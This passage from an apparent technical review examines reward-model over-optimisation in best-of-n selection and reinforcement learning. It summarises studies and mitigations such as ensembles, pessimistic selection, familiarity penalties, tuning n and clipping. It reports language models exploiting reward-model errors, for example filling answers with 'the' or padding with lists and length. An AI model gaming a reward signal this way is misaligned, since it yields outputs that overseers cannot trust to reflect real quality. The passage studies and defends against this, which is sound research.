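| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 16.5 |

Ranking accuracy is how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 50%. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance.

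These reward models were poor at ranking programs in general, and their selections got worse after at most two draws. None of them looks like a reward model that is reliable on ordinary outputs and fails only on very rare ones. With the last four models in the table, the chosen program was less likely to be correct than a random one. Errors that are independent of quality cannot make selection worse than random on average, however heavy their tails are, so at least the clear losses must involve errors that depend on quality.

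Starling-7B is the same reward model whose scores for Llama's texts looked light-tailed in 2024. The two studies used very different texts, so their results do not contradict each other. But a developer who took the light tail as a sign of safety would have been badly wrong about programming.

The errors also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus-7B's top eighth was 13.0 points better than average on programs by Llama-3-8B and 12.7 points worse on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also did better than average with some language models and worse with others. The error distribution therefore depends on both the reward model and the language model, so a developer who changes the language model has to measure it again.

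Incorrect programs near the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to be valid code and more likely to include a description of what the function does. This fits the idea that reward models overrate features that usually accompany good work, although the comparison does not show that these features caused the high scores.

As a check, Gui and colleagues included a crude scoring rule based on length. The responses it ranked in the top eighth were worse than average on all five tasks, including mathematics and science questions. Their method can therefore detect this failure outside programming, which makes it more convincing that none of the 13 trained reward models showed it there.

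### Score spread is a poor warning sign

Gui and colleagues tested whether a developer without correctness labels could tell from the scores alone when limiting n would help. They first split the prompts for each combination in two and checked whether a limit on n chosen from one half improved accuracy on the other. It clearly did in nine of 130 cases. They then measured how well three statistics predicted those nine cases, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

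The spread of the highest scores had an AUC of 0.36, but with so few positive cases this is not clearly different from guessing. Quality among the top-scoring answers had an AUC of 0.98 and ranking accuracy had 0.97, a difference small enough to be chance. The score spread failed because a long upper tail may consist of correct or incorrect answers. Ranking accuracy did well because the reward models that failed on the top-scoring answers were also bad at ranking the rest. Ranking accuracy might do worse on rare faults that matter only at large n, which a test with 32 answers cannot include.

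### An unfamiliar format can change the errors

Gui and colleagues also deliberately changed the errors of a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, in the mathematics test where it failed when it saw only the answers. The model scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems in four formats, so any change in the result had to come from the scores.

| What the reward model saw | Ranking accuracy | Top 1% compared with average (points) | Best n | Later fall (points) |
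|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Placeholder instead of the question | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Answer only, as a user's message | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |

Only the last drop is statistically clear. Pairing answers with the wrong questions lowered ranking accuracy almost as much as showing answers alone, but the top 1% stayed better than average. Two reward models with similar ranking accuracy can therefore behave differently under strong selection.

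In the format that failed, the highest-scoring answers tended to be shorter and less likely to contain a marked final answer, so a preference for length does not explain the result. The unfamiliar format is a likelier cause, since reward models normally score replies to a user, not the user's own messages. That would support Gao and colleagues' extremal explanation. The evidence is narrow, though. Skywork-Qwen3-4B ranked answers with 80% accuracy in the answer-only format, and Tulu showed no clear fall in the same format on grade-school mathematics.

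### A different meaning of "heavy tail"

The measurements in *Best-of-Tails* seem to contradict the evidence for light tails, because Hsu and colleagues report that some prompts have heavy-tailed scores. As mentioned earlier, they use the term for a different property, which is that many outputs score close to the maximum. With scores r on a scale from 0 to 1, they assume that the gap between a score and the maximum satisfies

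P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

A larger κ means a heavier tail in this sense. If the formula holds over the whole range, the share of outputs that score above 0.5 is 0.1% for κ = 0.1, 50% for κ = 1 and 93% for κ = 10.

Scores with an upper limit cannot have a heavy upper tail in the usual sense. When κ is large, the top outputs have nearly equal scores, and further draws hardly raise the top score, whereas under a power law they keep raising it by large amounts.

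Hsu and colleagues estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), which is very large for scores near the maximum. They used 500 open-ended prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with 1,024 responses to each, and the estimates varied widely between prompts. Each estimate used the top 32 scores, which gives a standard error of about 18% of κ, so sampling noise probably explains only part of the variation. They warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than 50 responses.

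These figures describe the scores, not the errors, because κ is the same whether the outputs near the maximum are excellent or terrible. The study measured quality separately, using another reward model trained on human preferences. By that measure, as n grew, best-of-n selections improved at first and then got worse. This is evidence of over-optimisation on open-ended tasks, but it does not show that the prompts with a large κ caused it.

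### What the data imply for the Gaussian and heavy-tailed accounts

A model with independent Gaussian errors describes these reward models poorly. Many of the score distributions are skewed, and errors usually vary more for incorrect answers than for correct ones. The Gaussian model may still be a reasonable approximation where accuracy keeps rising with n, as it did in most of the tests.

There is little evidence that independent heavy-tailed errors are the usual cause of over-optimisation at moderate n. Student-t distributions fitted the errors hardly better than normal distributions did, and the clearest failures came from reward models that ranked programs badly from the start. Errors that depend on quality, or on how familiar an input is, explain more of what researchers have observed. The question is still open at very large n. Gao and colleagues selected from up to 60,000 outputs,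 but none of these studies measured errors that far into the tail.

Almost all the evidence about errors comes from tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, the studies either measured only the reward model's scores or used a second reward model, whose errors may resemble those of the first.

All the samples also came from language models that had not been trained against the reward model being tested. Training can make rare outputs common. Kwa and colleagues showed this by using reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on an artificial score, which added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared to an ordinary reward model's score. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used the word slightly too often. Later it filled its answers with "the", and the score passed one billion, even though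 the KL penalty was adjusted automatically during training to keep the divergence near a target. The original model would hardly ever have written such text, so a sample of its outputs would have given little warning.

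## What corrections achieve and what that shows about the cause

Attempts to correct over-optimisation also test what causes it. If independent noise in the scores were the whole cause, averaging enough separately trained reward models would remove the problem, but averaging does not remove systematic errors that the models share. Some corrections would help in either case, so their success is weaker evidence of the cause.

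### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same outputs. The simplest way to combine their scores is to average them. If each member's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table below applies the earlier Gaussian formula to best-of-100, assuming true quality also has variance 1.

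| Scores used | Error variance | Average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

A perfect judge would reach 2.51. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited ensemble gets less than half of the possible improvement over a single reward model.

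Taking the lowest of the members' scores is more cautious than averaging them. If four members give an output 2 and the fifth gives it 50, the average is 11.6 but the minimum is 2. For independent errors with P(X > t) = 1/t³, the smallest of five exceeds t with probability 1/t¹⁵, while the tail of the average keeps the exponent 3. But if the errors are Gaussian and equally wide on every output, the minimum is worse than the average. It lowers all the scores by about the same amount, and with five independent members whose errors each have variance 1, it leaves an error variance of 0.45, compared with 0.2 for the average. The minimum should therefore beat the average only if the members disagree much more about some outputs than about others.

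Coste and colleagues compared these options in 2023 by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and they ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. They also tried a third score, the average of the five models' scores minus a multiple of their variance.

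With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single proxy, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the training labels were deliberately reversed. These gains show that chance differences between training runs caused part of the harm. With the reversed labels, the gold score still fell at large n under averaging, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. Equal Gaussian noise cannot easily explain why these two methods did better than averaging, which suggests that the ensemble members disagreed especially strongly about some high-scoring outputs.

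Over-optimisation was harder to correct in reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether sharing a pretrained model makes reward models' errors too similar. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. The 25 models' accuracy on ordinary test data typically varied by about a percentage point or less. But on summaries and dialogues, two reward models with different pretraining picked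 different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time.

The team then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose summaries by best-of-n. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Scores used (3-billion-parameter reward models) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
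| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

More varied ensemble members gave a larger improvement, as the correlation formula predicts. Taking the minimum score was generally slightly worse than the alternatives. Eisenstein and colleagues had to change the training loss to make the minimum meaningful. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so without the change each member could have had a different zero point for every prompt.

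Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reinforcement learning from exploiting errors that all the members shared. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

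These errors survive because the members learn the same associations from the same comparisons and extrapolate in the same direction far from them. Averaging the members' scores or taking the minimum preserves a shared error, and a variance penalty does not help because their scores agree. Gao and colleagues' extremal explanation accounts for these failures better than independent noise does.

Evaluation can have the same weakness. The judge that produced the win rates was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

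Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share most of one network. In one comparison, members with small trainable additions throughout the network were harder to exploit than members that differed only in their final layer. This fits the finding that variety matters, but it does not show that variety removes shared errors.

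The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when the members of an ensemble or a group of annotators disagree. It cut exploitation by up to 93.6% in simple simulated environments with artificial annotators. Singha explicitly assumes that expected error is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement. The lists and long summaries violate that assumption because the reward models agreed on them and were wrong.

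### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Bayesian shrinkage can change which option wins when some estimates are noisier than others. A pessimistic score has a similar effect, because it subtracts a multiple of each output's estimated uncertainty. If the multiple is 1, an output with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 3 loses to one with a score of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, because their adjusted scores are 2 and 3.5. If the uncertainty were equal for every output, the ranking would not change.

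Many corrections for the winner's curse improve only the forecast of how well the chosen policy will perform. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that if the chosen policy is ineffective, such corrections cannot find a better one. Their alternative weighs each policy's estimated improvement against its standard error. At its most cautious setting, it makes small changes to the current policy that are likely to be real improvements.

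*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to the whole selection rule instead of estimating each output's uncertainty. It assumes only that scores and true quality are bounded and that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the original model's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen outputs is at most nε². Their average error is therefore at most ε√n, a bound that grows with every extra draw.

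Their rule gives an output with score U the weight

max(0, (U − c)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the threshold c makes the weights average 1 over the original model's outputs. The algorithm estimates c from one batch of outputs. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each output with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Once n is large enough, extra draws barely change the weights, so they do not increase the pressure on the reward model's errors.

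For example, suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scores are exact except that one output in 400 has a true quality of 0 but gets a score of 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05.

| Selection rule | Chance of returning a faulty output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 5% | 0.91 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 92% | 0.08 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.01, large n | 3.5% | 0.92 |

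Best-of-n peaks at about n = 20 here, and the pessimistic rule slightly exceeds that peak without a limit on n. Huang and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen β, the rule's worst-case guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor, given the reward model's mean squared error and how readily the original model produces good outputs. True quality can still peak early and then fall, but not below the guaranteed level.

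In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule did not fall. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the guarantee covers both random noise and systematic faults. The rule's main drawback is that it also limits selection when high scores are reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that the rule often fails to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

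### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block propose penalising unfamiliar outputs directly. They train a second, smaller network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. This network predicts poorly on outputs unlike those answers, so its squared error measures unfamiliarity. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the output with the highest result.

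They trained the second network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on those and on two harder sets. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

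Because the penalty comes from a single reward model and does not average away noise, its success is better evidence of large errors on unfamiliar outputs than an ensemble's success is. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the score worked better than combining familiarity with the score, so high scores there were often misleading. The combined method also failed to prevent a large drop on BigBench-Hard.

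The type of unfamiliarity being penalised also matters. When the second network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9% with any mixture of score and penalty, compared with 81.0% for the proposed version. Larger second networks predicted more accurately but were worse at detecting unfamiliar outputs, apparently because they could predict the representations of those outputs too.

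Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first to 996th among 1,000 candidates. That answer contained a reasoning error but also lacked the final line that the instructions required. A familiar format can help identify correct answers on such tests even if it is not a sign of quality in general.

### Drawing fewer outputs

Limiting n leaves the reward model's errors unchanged but gives best-of-n fewer chances to select overrated responses. With independent Gaussian errors, true quality never falls as n grows, so limiting n cannot improve it. If a limit clearly improves quality on new prompts, some other kind of error must be present.

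HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the best n using a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and measurements of true quality. It converts the scores to ranks q between 0 and 1 and finds the n at which

∫ Q(q) (1 + n log q) q^(n−1) dq = 0,

where Q(q) is the average true quality at rank q. The left-hand side is the rate at which the chosen output's quality changes with n. As n increases, ranks above e^(−1/n) gain weight and lower ranks lose it, so the solution is where the two effects on quality cancel out. At n = 100, the dividing line is the 99th percentile.

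HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n candidates but favours higher scores. In a simulation with 60,000 responses, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality in the top 5% of scores. The tuned version achieved about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. They used an ordinary search over settings for trained proxies like those in Coste and colleagues' study, and this also found values that avoided the fall in the gold score.

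HedgeTune makes no assumption about why quality falls, so it works whether the cause is heavy-tailed errors, unfamiliar outputs or something else. But it assumes that quality has at most one turning point, which is not always true. In the earlier example where quality fell and then recovered, the equation has more than one solution, and one of them is the worst n in that range.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no correctness labels. After drawing at least 32 answers to a problem, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group has the wider spread, the rule estimates n*, the number of answers at which the top incorrect score matches the top correct one, and stops once it has drawn that many.

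With the reward model RAMO, the stopping rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where best-of-n made answers worse, but it did not improve accuracy elsewhere. These results support the idea that wider errors on incorrect answers cause some of the harm. However, the rule depends on the scores separating into the right two groups. It may also stop too late, because accuracy can peak long before n*, and the minimum of 32 draws prevents it from stopping at a very early peak.

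Gui and colleagues set a limit from labelled data instead. They split the prompts in half. If a reward model's four top answers were correct less often than average on the first half, they limited n to the value that had worked best on that half. They measured the result on the second half, because choosing the best n and reporting its accuracy on the same prompts would itself produce an optimizer's curse.

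The limit raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. On the six pairs where the top answers were worse than average, it raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points. Spread over all 65 pairs, those six gains come to 0.85 points, so they account for essentially the whole improvement. A soft version of best-of-n based on ranks did about as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six. Over-optimisation in these data therefore came from particular reward models on a programming test, and a universal limit on n would have lowered accuracy elsewhere.

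### Adjusting caution to the scores

Best-of-Tails, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed, sets a different level of caution for each prompt. It estimates κ, their measure of how many outputs score close to the maximum, and calculates

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts, and picks one of the n candidates with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

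where r is the candidate's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is a fixed setting. When α is close to 1, this weight is approximately e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the highest scores. When α is 2, the weight is 1 + r/λ, which favours them only mildly. With λ = 0.1, an output that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under the bold extreme. It is 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

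Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. With best-of-n and its soft version, accuracy typically peaked and then fell. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later fall seen with best-of-n. The same pattern held on open-ended prompts.

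The method's theory assumes a given mean squared error and calls for caution when many scores are near the maximum, whether or not those scores are wrong. The method's success shows that a compromise between bold and cautious selection can work well, but it does not show that heavy-tailed errors caused the original problem. The main comparison was with methods at the two extremes, so a fixed intermediate α might achieve some of the same gain.

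### Clipping high scores

Clipping replaces every score above a limit L with L. In reinforcement learning, this stops a few very large scores from dominating the average. In best-of-n, it creates ties among the outputs that score above L. If the developer breaks ties at random, best-of-n with a large n returns a random output from that group, and raising n further doesn't change this.

Clipping makes sense if differences between scores above L are mostly error. This is true in the earlier two-value example with Student-t errors, where the chance that an output is good peaks at a score of 2.3. Clipping at 2.3 raises the chance that best-of-10,000 returns a good output from 54% to 73%, which matches the best that ordinary best-of-n achieves at any n. With independent Gaussian errors, clipping would discard useful information, because higher scores always indicate higher average quality.

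Clipping does the most harm when true quality is heavy-tailed. Suppose P(V > t) = 1/t² for t of at least 1, and the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-10,000 then selects outputs with an average quality of about 177. If the developer clips the scores at 10, the average drops to about 20, because an output with a quality of 11 is nearly as likely to be selected as one with a quality of 500. A developer therefore needs to check the quality of some outputs that score above the proposed limit before clipping.
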